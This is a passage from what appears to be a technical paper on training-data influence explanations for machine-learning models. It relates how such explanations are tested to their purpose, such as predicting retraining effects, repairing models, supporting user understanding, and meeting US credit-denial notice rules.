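| Retraining without the example | Yes, if chance doesn't explain it | Paired or repeated retraining |
| A small change to the finished model | No | The PBRF or a few training steps |
| What training tends to produce | Only a poor match with the average | Many runs with and without the example |
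| Evidence for the output | No | Whether the text supports the output |
| Fixing the model | Not by itself | Whether the repair works |
| Understanding and decisions | Only if people are misled | Predictions or decisions by users |

If an explanation is supposed to establish what retraining would do, it fails when its scores poorly match retraining results that are measured precisely enough. A good match isn't always sufficient. In the duplicate example, scores of zero for both copies match leave-one-out retraining perfectly, but a list meant to explain the label would have to include both copies because they are the only examples that support that label.

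Developers who plan to repair a model by deleting a large group of training examples need a good prediction of the group's effect. Even poor scores can help if a person checks each label, as the mislabelling experiments showed.

Understanding is the hardest case because it depends on how people interpret the list of examples. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' survey wanted to remove examples to find out whether they "were causing confusion within the model". Someone who reads influence scores this way will draw false conclusions if the scores don't predict the effect of removal. Calling the examples "similar cases" would avoid that implication, but it would no longer explain what caused the prediction.

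Shanklin and colleagues argue that how we test an explanation should depend on its purpose and the rules that govern it. They analyze explanations by input features, and their main case is the notice that a US lender must send after refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the stated reasons to describe accurately "the factors actually considered or scored". Ten past borrowers are not such factors, so the bank's list would probably fail even if every influence score were exact. The bank's developers could still use the list to look for faulty records, and for that they would need to check the records more than the scores.
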